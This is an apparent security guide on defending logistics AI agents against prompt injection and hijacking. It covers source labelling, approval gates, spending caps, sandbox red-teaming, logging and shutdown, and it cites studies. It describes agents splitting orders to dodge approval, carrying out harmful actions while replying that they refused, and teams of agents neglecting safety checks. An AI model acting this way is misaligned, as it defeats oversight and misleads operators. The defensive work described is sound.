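Kolluri and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with newer models. Several of them had also worked on FIDES, so this wasn't an independent replication. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because the protected agents had to work without human approval, while the unprotected ones in effect had unlimited approval. When nobody was available to approve calls, an ordinary agent running o3-mini completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their version, Prudentia, gives the planning model the rules so that it can account for them in its plans, and it completed 59.1%.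 By this measure, a company can leave more work to an agent when the system tracks sources.

### SEAgent's map of information flow

SEAgent, Ji and colleagues' proposed defence, labels whole tools rather than individual values. Each tool's labels cover what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. As the agents work, SEAgent maps how information has passed between users, agents, tools and databases. Its rules block certain paths, such as any path from an unverified outside source to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that changes something, however many agents lie between them.

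On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to 0%. The researchers used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure how much ordinary work SEAgent prevented. There, SEAgent chose the correct tools and values about as often as an unprotected agent and wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to book an appointment or save a health record.

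Freight agents routinely need to do what the rule forbids, such as reading a carrier's email and then booking that carrier, so the hypothetical carrier would have to make exceptions for most of its bookings. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, whereas the hypothetical carrier's own rules block such calls.

With its memory feature on, SEAgent used about a third more tokens than an unprotected agent on API-Bank's short tasks, and took three to six seconds instead of about two. In longer conversations among several agents, tested with the security rules switched off, it used 32% to 39% fewer tokens because it passed on only the relevant history.

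### Separating the proposal from the action

All these defences try to keep untrusted text from influencing the agent's decisions. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instead assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and asks what could still prevent harm. The architecture divides the work among four roles. A planner, which may be the hijacked agent, proposes an action. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or requests approval. An executor carries out only what the gate has accepted, and an auditor later reviews the records. The agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the records.

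Jing tested 313 commands on one Windows computer, so the results concern files and system settings, not freight. The main measure was the share of 117 disguised dangerous commands that got through:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Basic gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

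A sandbox limits which parts of the computer a program can change, and it accounts for all of the last drop. The hypothetical carrier's equivalent would be to restrict the account in the transport management system as well as the gateway in front of it. The 7.7% relies on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the commands against the real sandbox, five took effect (7.6%), but they weren't the ones the simulation had predicted.

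The security controls blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate accepted all six, but the sandbox refused them because its list of permitted folders was narrower. A carrier could have the same problem if its gateway approves a change that its dispatch software doesn't allow, so the carrier should check the two sets of permissions against each other.

Jing also tried relying on instructions alone. When told to require approval for anything dangerous, Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of a sample of disguised commands, and GPT-6 Astra let through all of them. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that a hijacked agent might approve its own request. Fewer commands would have gone through if a person had answered these requests.

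The experiment exposed two mistakes that a freight company could easily repeat. An early version checked the description of an approved action but not the file it would run, so an attacker could swap the file after approval. Another version accepted the same approval twice. If a dispatcher approves carrier C-318 for load 4471 at $1,850, the approval should cover exactly those values and expire after one booking.

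### A rate offer with a new address

Suppose a planner asks the hypothetical carrier's agent to handle C-318's reply about load 4471. The email offers to haul the load for $1,850 and asks for delivery to a different warehouse. The carrier uses the two-model design with source records and has restored the agent's "change destination" tool for planners' tasks.

The planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a plan to extract the rate and any new address, book the carrier, and change the destination if the email gives a new one. The reading model then finds the two values, and the program labels everything that the calls will use:

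| Value | Source | Label | Call that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load 4471 | Planner's request | Trusted | Both |
| Carrier C-318 | Verified list | Trusted | Book carrier |
| $1,850 | Email | Untrusted number | Book carrier |
| New delivery address | Email | Untrusted text | Change destination |

The booking rule accepts an untrusted rate if it is a number within the load's limit of $1,900, so the booking goes through. The destination rule accepts an address only from the customer's order or file, so it blocks the second call and the load keeps its original address. If the email had tricked the reading model into returning $1,900 as the rate, the carrier would have lost $50.

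The result would be different if the carrier had labelled all email from verified carriers as trusted. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. But a thief who has taken over C-318's mailbox would pass that test, so the carrier should still label the email as untrusted.

As with a refused rate, the agent's reply to C-318 should leave out the details. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker can learn private information from seeing the values in a refused request. In the plan the paper examined, seeing only the name of the refused tool was harmless.

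### Confirming values that look right

The booking could still be part of a theft, because a thief who controls C-318's mailbox can offer a rate that the rules allow. Labels can show that the rate came from an email, but not whether C-318's dispatcher wrote it. An emailed request to switch the delivery to another of the customer's warehouses has the same problem, because that address is already on file.

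An employee has to confirm these values by calling a phone number that was on file for the carrier before the email arrived. For load 4471, the employee would call C-318 and ask which truck and driver will collect the load. Asking for the details is safer than reading them out, since a busy person may agree to anything that sounds familiar. For a change of address, the employee should call the customer, who decides where the goods go. The agent shouldn't choose the number for either call.

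The employee then enters the confirmed value in the dispatch software, which records the employee as the source. This resembles what Kolluri and colleagues call endorsement, in which a person marks untrusted data as trusted and the agent can then act on it. In their example, a user endorses an email containing ten harmless tasks, and the agent completes all ten without asking again. In freight, endorsing one value at a time is safer, because an email with a genuine rate can also contain a false address.

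At the rate found in the audit, address changes would require about one call a day. Confirming all 20 bookings would take an hour at three minutes per call, a small burden compared with losing a load. If nobody answers, the truck should keep its original destination, and a load that a carrier hasn't confirmed should stay at the dock.

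## Choosing which actions need approval and limiting the rest

The hypothetical carrier could require a person to approve every booking, order, reroute and maintenance edit, but it gave this work to an agent to avoid doing that. The six cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, in guidance that CISA (2026), one of the six, released on 1 May. Under that advice, the carrier would hand over much less. C.H. Robinson says its technology already handles 92% of its 4PL shipments autonomously.

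### The agencies' advice and the case against it

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give several reasons for caution. An agent depends on many connected parts, so a fault or an attack in one can spread to the others. The same request can lead to different actions on different days. Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them, and when several agents share a decision, it is hard to tell which one caused an error. Standards and test methods are still immature. Until they improve, the agencies want companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a low-value process is needed. For example, a carrier that emails warehouses to confirm appointments already in their booking systems could stop sending those emails.

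The companies' main arguments are speed and staffing. In Air Freight News' *C.H. Robinson unveils world’s first AI tech* (2026), the division's president, Jordan Kass, argues that good logistics used to depend on talented people, and that "talent didn't scale". Agents work in every time zone and can handle a sudden rise in orders. A slow broker will lose freight to one that quotes in seconds. C.H. Robinson (2026) also reports 42% fewer unnecessary return trips for missed pickups, and that carriers book the loads its AI recommends four times faster. Transport Topics' *How AI Is Transforming Logistics Operations* reports that automation has passed 90% at some other brokers, whose margins are tight.

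Neither the agencies nor the companies give a carrier enough information to decide which actions need approval. The agencies don't compare an agent's mistakes with those of the clerks it replaces, or say whether booking a truck is a low-risk task. Their guidance also includes controls for high-stakes actions, which implies that agents may encounter them. The companies publish the share of shipments they automate, but not how many bookings went wrong or which actions need a person's approval. In September, Loadsmart (2026) launched agents backed by human freight operators, which is reassuring only if an operator sees a bad booking before the truck leaves.

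Much of the disagreement disappears if the company sorts individual calls by risk instead of whole jobs. Booking a carrier that has delivered 200 loads is low-risk by most standards, but booking one that nobody at the company has dealt with isn't. The agent can handle both bookings, provided it needs approval to complete the risky one.

### Placing the approval gates

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest of these to estimate, because nobody knows how many hostile messages a carrier receives. How soon someone would notice a bad action is easier to judge, and it determines whether being able to reverse the action is any use. For each kind of call, the carrier can work through these steps:

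1. Ask whether a call that passes the rules could still injure someone. If so, put it behind a gate, even if it costs nothing.
2. Otherwise, estimate the loss from that call, repeated until somebody noticed. If the company can afford it, a cap is enough.
3. If it can't, ask whether somebody would notice in time to undo the action. If not, use a gate or delay the action.
4. Count how many past calls each gate would have stopped. If an approver couldn't read that many properly, narrow the condition.

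The operator has to set these conditions, and the agencies say explicitly that the agent must not decide when it needs approval. A hijacked agent would present the thief's booking as routine, and so would an uncompromised agent that had accepted the thief's email as genuine. The approval requirement should therefore depend on facts in the company's records, such as whether the carrier has ever completed a load for the company. Letting the agent request extra approvals does no harm, as long as it can't waive any.

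Instead of spending four and a half hours a day on all 135 actions, suppose the hypothetical carrier gates only the calls in the third column, again at two minutes each:

| Action | Daily number | Calls that wait for approval | Calls that go ahead within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier booking | 20 | 3 with new carriers | 17 |
| Parts order | 15 | 2 over $500 | 13 |
| Reroute | 40 | 1 that changes the final destination | 39 |
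| Maintenance-record edit | 60 | 4 that clear a safety defect | 56 |
| Total | 135 | 10, taking 20 minutes | 125 |

The audit found an average of three cleared defects a day, so planning for four leaves some margin. The carrier's rules would have blocked most of these ten calls outright, but the gate holds them for a decision.

Two minutes is enough to read a request but not to make a phone call, and the calls to confirm bookings and addresses would add about an hour a day. The right approver depends on the action. A dispatcher can judge a new address, but only someone who has seen the truck or the mechanic's signed job sheet should approve clearing a brake defect. If nobody responds in time, the request should lapse, so the load keeps its old destination and the truck stays parked.

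### How often people approve without checking

No study has measured how well dispatchers review an agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, which comes from coding. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, its coding agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, but this is weak evidence on its own because most requests are safe.

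Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Having little at stake does not explain the decline during the session as easily, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

People outside software did better but still approved many actions they hadn't requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people a simulated day with an assistant that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who decided on each action individually approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40%). They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. The unrequested action they approved most often was a phone call to the airport,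 which many people would consider harmless. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of unrequested actions.

Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after random assignment ended, so the comparison between groups is less certain. Still, a carrier shouldn't choose "ask" just to avoid deciding. If the agent never needs to pay new suppliers, the rule for those payments should be "never".

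People may frequently approve an agent's requests without trusting it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Many products nevertheless offer a button that turns one approval into a permanent permission. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about system commands. The hypothetical carrier should remove the permanent-permission button from all four gates.

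Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to explore what fatigue does to an approval policy. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*. After that, the chance of catching one at request number *n* is:

*r* = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), but never less than 0.2

With *C* = 25, the reviewer's performance reaches its minimum at the 65th request. At the hypothetical carrier, a reviewer who checked all 135 actions would catch about 46% of bad ones spread evenly over the day, while one who checked only ten would catch them all. Turan chose these settings rather than measuring them, and no real reviewer starts out perfect. If the reviewer caught 17% of bad actions, the rate Anthropic measured early in a session, they would miss about five out of six even with only ten requests to check.

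An attacker can also tire the reviewer deliberately. In Turan's simulation, one malicious action hidden among 50 routine ones got through 40% of the time when the company reviewed 88% of routine actions, and never when it reviewed 26%. A thief could try this on the carrier by applying under a dozen false company names in one afternoon. If the gate for new carriers normally receives three requests a day, the twelfth in a day should alert a manager instead of joining the queue.

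### What the approver has to see

Many approval requests show the command an agent will run but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 31 of them, the request showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A similar request in freight software would be to set the field "dest_id" to 88213, which a dispatcher can't judge without looking up the old and new addresses.

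The danger may also lie outside the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in that action. Moving a delivery appointment is harmless, and a new address may be too, but a thief needs both to stop the warehouse from reporting a missing truck. The carrier's request could therefore look like this, with invented details:

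```
CHANGE FINAL DESTINATION   load 4471, electronics, $210,000
from      customer's warehouse (14 earlier deliveries)
to        address with no earlier deliveries
source    email received at 02:14
recent    agent postponed this delivery 6 minutes ago
effect    driver receives the new address immediately
undo      possible until the driver unloads
confirm   name and number of the person you phoned: ________
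```

Ordinary code should fill in every line of the approval request from the company's records. If the agent wrote the request and believed the thief's email, it might in good faith describe the change as a correction agreed with the customer, repeating the email's claim in more trustworthy language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to produce harmless-looking summaries for human reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for the same reason that human approval is meaningful only if the person can see what is happening without relying on the agent.

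Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it built its automated approver. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the approver receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because these could lead it to a bad decision. When the engineers included the explanations and the tools' results, the approver was worse at recognising actions that went too far. Nobody has run the same comparison with dispatchers, but they can also be persuaded to approve bad actions.

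The line for the phone call matters because reviewers can work hard and still skip the step that would reveal a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising a coding agent ran tests and inspected results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A dispatcher could likewise spend two minutes studying a genuine-looking email and not detect a theft. If the approve button stays inactive until the dispatcher enters whom they called, the review at least includes the one step that could reveal the theft.

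### Caps, rate limits and delays

The other 125 actions go ahead without approval, so the carrier needs to limit their total cost. For example, a hostile message could get the agent to buy $5,000 worth of unnecessary parts from a listed supplier. A $500 cap on each order would block a single $5,000 order, but not ten orders of $500, or even a hundred. If the carrier adds a daily cap of $3,000, the seventh $500 order fails, and the carrier can lose at most $3,000 a day.

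An agent can also avoid the approval gate by splitting an order, because a $900 order needs approval but two $450 orders don't. The policy check should add up recent orders for the same supplier or truck and hold the order that takes the total past $500. The daily cap should cover a rolling 24 hours. If it reset at midnight, the agent could spend $3,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $3,000 two minutes later.

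A daily cap doesn't limit the total loss if the orders continue. The carrier might not notice bad parts orders for two weeks, by which time they could cost $42,000. A weekly cap of $10,000 would reduce that to $20,000. All these figures assume the cap counts delivery charges and tax, and covers every agent that can order parts. They exclude orders a person has approved.

The caps must also leave room for ordinary work. The 13 daily orders that need no approval can average $230 each without exceeding $3,000. An attacker could use up the allowance on junk orders and leave a truck waiting for brake pads, so orders that employees place themselves shouldn't count toward the allowance.

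Bookings need a different kind of cap because the cargo is worth much more than the freight charge. Thieves who took over a verified outside carrier's email account could accept several loads in an afternoon, and the average theft in the FBI's figures was worth $273,990. The carrier booking the loads could limit the loss to one load per stolen account by allowing each outside carrier only one undelivered load at a time, unless a dispatcher approves more.

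Rate limits stop sudden bursts of activity. The agencies recommend them for interrupting long-running tasks and disrupting attacks. The hypothetical carrier might allow five bookings an hour. That limit wouldn't stop an agent that repeated a mistake at its normal pace all weekend, so the carrier should set lower limits for the hours when nobody is watching.

Delaying an agent's actions gives employees time to catch problems, but only if they review those actions before they take effect. The agent can't wait an hour to send a truck around a closed road, whereas most parts orders can wait until the afternoon. The carrier could keep the orders as drafts and release them together at 3 p.m., after an employee has looked through the list. Seven orders of $480 to one supplier would stand out there, even though each one looks ordinary.

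There is some evidence that people pay more attention to a list or a plan than to individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. They may reject a plan because it is inefficient, though, so this doesn't prove that they would detect fraud. A list also lets someone who doesn't read it accept 13 orders with one click.

Automatic limits can greatly reduce approval requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer requests when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox. The paper warns that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. For the carrier, one missing limit could affect all 125 actions that nobody reviews.

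### A second agent as the approver

A second agent can review every action at any hour without getting tired. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes and by a person as well when the stakes are high. But two agents aren't necessarily safer than one, because each may leave the checking to the other.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect, known as diffusion of responsibility. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the result showed which goal the agents sacrificed. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

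With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A carrier therefore can't predict how a group of agents will behave by testing a single agent.

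Team members were less likely to test the finished program. When they did find that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. These differences explained 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less on the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each piece of work. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. They got the best results when they made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with power to change any part of it, and had the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought most teams close to the single agent's results, though a gap of eight points remained on the news task with Claude Opus 4.6.

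All the models were Claude models, and the study included no attacker and no freight. But the carrier's agents could fail in the same way as the study's reviewers. One agent might confirm that a rate is within the limit and assume that another has checked the company's identity. To avoid this, the carrier could make one agent responsible for each shipment as a whole, with access to all its records and a written list of unacceptable outcomes. The safety lead in the experiment could edit everything, which would be far too much access for a freight agent. Letting the freight agent only hold calls would be safer, although Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this.

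Anthropic's automated approver has a narrower job, and the evidence for it is better. It compares each tool call with the user's messages and a list of forbidden kinds of action. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

The approver did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but allowed the action because something in the conversation resembled permission. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. At that rate, it would wrongly block one of the hypothetical carrier's calls about once every two days.

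When an outsider's email starts the task, the carrier would have to give the approver the task's written permissions instead of a user's request. The carrier could also copy Anthropic's rule of stopping the agent and bringing in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

Despite these results, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its testers could judge only the text in front of them, which software can read at least as well, but a carrier's employees can also check things outside the software. A dispatcher can phone the customer, and a mechanic can look at the brakes. The carrier should therefore use a second agent to screen all 135 actions and have employees review only the ten that need such checks.

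### Safety limits for trucks and warehouse machines

Requiring approval can stop a bad order, but it is too slow for controlling a moving crane. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as conveyors, cranes and loading doors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer organisations to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for governing AI in these settings. A language model can take several seconds to respond, and it may misread a situation or stop working when the network fails. The equipment has to remain safe in each case, so the limits that protect people must work without the agent.

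A warehouse robot's own scanner should stop its motors when someone steps in front of it, and an emergency stop button should cut the power directly. The agent may send the robot to fetch a pallet but should have no tool for raising the speed limit, switching off the scanner or restarting a machine after an emergency stop.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to chemical plants. Its framework judges actions that a language model proposes for a reactor or a distillation column. The operator sets the model's authority, which can shrink when sensor readings become unreliable but can't grow in response to arguments from the model. A proposal that fails any safety check is rejected, whatever its other merits. Holding, verifying and calling a person all count as correct answers when the evidence is poor. The framework evaluates proposals in tests and doesn't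 control live equipment, so a warehouse would still need its own certified safety systems.

An agent can also endanger people without controlling a machine directly. If it changes a pallet's recorded weight from 1,200 kilograms to 200, the warehouse software may assign the pallet to a shelf that can't hold it. The crane should weigh the pallet and reject the job if the weight doesn't match the record. Some fleets can also disable a truck's engine remotely to stop a thief. The agent shouldn't have that tool, and the unit in the truck should reject the command while the truck is moving, even if a dispatcher sends it.

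## Testing the limits, watching for misuse and recovering

The hypothetical carrier now has rules, caps and approval gates, but someone could have set one up wrongly. If an employee types a rate limit as $19,000 instead of $1,900, nobody may notice until the agent books a load at ten times the price. The carrier should check for such mistakes before launch and after every change to the model, tools or rules.

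### Attacking a copy of the software

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox before they touch live systems. Here, that means a copy of the carrier's software in which the agent's actions have no real consequences. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built a useful model for one, with more than 50 simulated versions of programs such as Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker plants hostile text, learns from each failure and tries again. Separate code then inspects the records to see whether, for example, a payment went out. The carrier could do the same on a smaller scale:

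1. Copy the transport management, dispatch, purchasing and maintenance software, and fill the copies with invented loads. Give them their own passwords, and send all outgoing emails, payments and driver messages to a file.
2. Install the same model, tool descriptions, rules and caps that will run live.
3. Give the agent a normal day's work. Include awkward but honest requests, such as a genuine change of address and a misspelled message about failing brakes.
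4. Plant hostile text at each known entry point, first one at a time and then in combination.
5. Let testers see how each attempt failed and adapt the next one.
6. After each attempt, compare every record with its starting value, then reset the copy.

Testers should record harmful calls, legitimate calls wrongly blocked and tasks completed. The number of harmful calls is not enough to judge an agent, because an agent that refuses everything makes none. Testers should also count the harmful calls the agent proposes separately from those the software carries out. If the agent proposes 40 and the policy check stops all 40, the carrier is relying entirely on the check to prevent them and should be very careful about editing it.

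Comparing the records in step 6 is essential. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two common toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their reply, so a tester who read only the reply would have recorded a successful defence. Attacks through tools and their descriptions also succeeded more often than attacks through ordinary content, which is a reason to test every new connector.

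*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) is one of the few studies to include freight. It tested telephone agents for banking, IT support and logistics dispatch. The dispatch agent could reschedule deliveries, update addresses and negotiate rates. An attacking model held 250 conversations with each of seven models, adapting its approach over up to ten turns. It got past the identity check in 9% to 18% of attempts when the agents could read customer records directly, and in none when they could only send queries to the database.

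Even with restricted access, attempts to gain extra authority succeeded in 3% to 15% of cases, and planting false instructions became slightly easier with five of the seven models. A carrier that tested only for stolen identities would have missed this. Li and colleagues don't report the logistics results separately, the models are old, and another model judged success from transcripts. Human callers got past the identity check more often than synthetic voices did, so the carrier should include people among its testers.

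### How many clean trials are enough

If hostile trials are independent and each has the same chance of failure, *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, 300 trials would all be clean only 4.9% of the time, so a carrier that sees 300 clean trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, at the same confidence level.

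| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), another robotics paper, shows that a flawed system can pass a test of 100 trials. A robot skill that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing all 100 without a failure, and one that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance.

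The trials also have to be different enough to count as independent. Ten emails reworded thirty times each aren't 300 independent trials, because an agent that resists one version will probably resist the others. Each trial should combine a different load, entry point and story. The testers' adaptive attempts don't count towards the 300 either, since each one builds on the last. If a harmful call gets through, the carrier should fix the cause and start again with new scenarios, because repeating the old ones would only show that the agent can pass tests it has already been given.

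Adaptive attempts can also provide more evidence per test than fixed ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers an attack campaign that would break a weak system 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean trials from a fixed set testing for a one-in-a-thousand failure. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, but the carrier may well learn more from a few days with skilled testers than from thousands of stock attacks.

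A failure rate below 1% may still be too high. If the carrier receives about 110 hostile messages a year, as assumed earlier, a 1% rate would let through roughly one a year. The rate could be higher if real attackers are better than the testers.

By the same arithmetic, if the carrier replays a week of 945 legitimate actions and the rules block none of them, it can expect at most about three false denials a week. After changing one rule, the carrier can rerun the test cases for the policy check in minutes, because the check is ordinary code and gives the same answer each time, but after changing the model it needs to rerun the full set of trials.

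### Why a correct result doesn't prove safe steps

An agent can complete a task correctly and still do something harmful along the way. In September, *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ordinary requests, such as removing personal details from a document. The agent searched for a suitable program and found three with similar names. All three produced the same correct output, but one was a counterfeit that also did something forbidden, such as sending data elsewhere or reading an unrelated file. The agent could inspect the code before running it, and neither the request nor the programs contained hostile instructions.

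The study covered 7,549 trials with 20 models and eight agent set-ups. In the first experiment, the agent produced a correct output in all 180 trials but ran the counterfeit in 27 of them, all among the 60 trials in which the counterfeit came first in the search results. Across all 20 models, agents ran the counterfeit in 167 of 1,500 trials (11.1%) and completed the task in all 167. A tester who checked only the outputs could not have told these runs from the safe ones.

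In the 60 trials where the counterfeit came first, telling the agent to compare all three programs cut failures from 27 to none. The instruction worked less well when the harmful code was in a file that the main program loaded, and it made almost no difference on two new tasks (26 failures in 60 trials without it, 25 with it).

Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never ran the counterfeit program when they could choose among three. When Xu and colleagues offered only the counterfeit, the models ran it in 55 of 175 trials. They had avoided it partly because something better was available. A carrier could see the same result if its agent passed every test with three document converters and later found that only the counterfeit one was working.

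Xu and colleagues didn't test freight software, and an agent that can't install programs avoids this danger. But the carrier's employees choose connectors too, and a connector that accurately turns rate confirmations into records could also be copying them to a competitor. The sandbox should therefore log every network connection, file read and record change, and testers should fail any run that does something the task didn't require.

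### What to log

Once the agent is live, the carrier needs similar evidence for every action. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, November 2026) argues that ordinary logs miss the points where information moves, for example from an email into the model's input, or from there into saved notes. Shah and Kathrotia's software writes a record at each of these points. Each record includes a fingerprint calculated from the previous one, so anyone who edits or deletes a record breaks the chain of fingerprints.

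The researchers tested the new records on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a reused approval or an instruction hidden in outside text. The records identified the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone and 10.8% for a standard log of the agent's activity. Without the links from each piece of text to its source, the new records' rate fell to 48.3%. The researchers chose the faults and designed the records to catch them, so the records would probably do worse on a live system, but the gap is large enough to justify logging more than tool calls.

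For the hypothetical carrier, the record of one changed address might contain:

| What to log | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Text read | Saved copy of an email, with its sender and arrival time | Finding every other task that used the email |
| Rule applied | Destination rule, version 12: hold for approval | Finding out whether the rule or the approver failed |
| Credential used | Ten-minute token for load 5120 | Linking the call to one task and one agent |
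| Approver | Dispatcher's name, values approved, number phoned, times used | Spotting an approval that the software used twice |
| Value before and after | Customer's warehouse; new address | Restoring the record |
| Versions | Model, tool descriptions and rules in force | Repeating the event in the sandbox |

The records take up little storage. Shah and Kathrotia's averaged 524 bytes each, so even 50 records for each of the carrier's 135 daily actions would take up about 3.5 megabytes a day, plus the saved messages.

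The agent must not be able to change the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person reviews it.

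### Warning signs in freight

The carrier should have ordinary code search the log for changes that look harmless alone but suspicious together. The search should include employees' changes, because a thief with a dispatcher's password leaves much the same pattern as a hijacked agent.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A carrier's contact or bank details change, then someone books it | A thief has taken over its identity | Call the old number |
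| A delivery is postponed, then its address changes | A thief is diverting the load and delaying discovery | Call the driver, then the customer |
| A defect closes with no job sheet, or while the truck is moving | Nobody made the repair | Stop the truck and inspect it |
| One supplier receives several orders just under $500 | The agent is splitting orders to avoid approval | Hold the orders |
| Most agreed rates are close to the limit | Carriers have learned the limit, or someone has manipulated the agent | Read the negotiations |
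| Several refused calls follow one message | The agent is looking for another way to obey it | Suspend the task and search for similar messages |

Some signs of misuse appear outside the software. In February, Truck News' *FMCSA warns of 'aggressive' phishing campaign targeting fleets* (2026) described fraudulent emails sent to carriers in the regulator's name. An employee who has entered a password after such an email should be able to report it without fear of punishment, and the carrier should then review that account's recent changes.

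The carrier averages one change of final address a day. If these changes arrive at random, an alert set at four changes in a day would go off by chance about seven days a year, and one set at five about once a year. Five is the more practical threshold, but a thief needs only one change, so this alert can only supplement the check on each address.

### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

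Suppose a dispatcher discovers on Sunday evening that the agent has been acting on a hostile email since Friday evening. At its usual rate, it has made 40 bookings, 30 parts orders, 80 reroutes and 120 maintenance edits. The carrier should respond in this order:

1. **Stop the agent mid-task.** Set the gateway to refuse all its calls, including any already waiting in a queue.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** Cancel its tokens, including those held by vendors, and suspend its account without deleting it.
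3. **Hold unpaid orders.** Freeze payments and draft orders, and keep newly booked loads at the dock until someone has confirmed the carrier.
4. **Phone drivers on altered routes.** Start with changed destinations. Tell drivers not to unload until a dispatcher has checked the address with the customer.
5. **Ground vehicles whose defects the agent cleared.** Have drivers already on the road stop at the nearest safe place, and keep each truck parked until a mechanic has inspected it.
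6. **Restore the records.** Use a history that the agent can't edit.

One person can finish the first three steps in minutes if the carrier has already prepared the switches. A second employee should start making calls about the trucks immediately, because those calls could prevent a death.

An agent's own stop button isn't enough to halt its work, because a task can leave behind queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations that still take effect after the agent has stopped (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*). In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action went through in both runs where they only cancelled the task, but failed in both runs where they withdrew the task's authority and also set the receiving system to refuse it. They also cite *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), which found tasks in common agent software that continued after they were cancelled.

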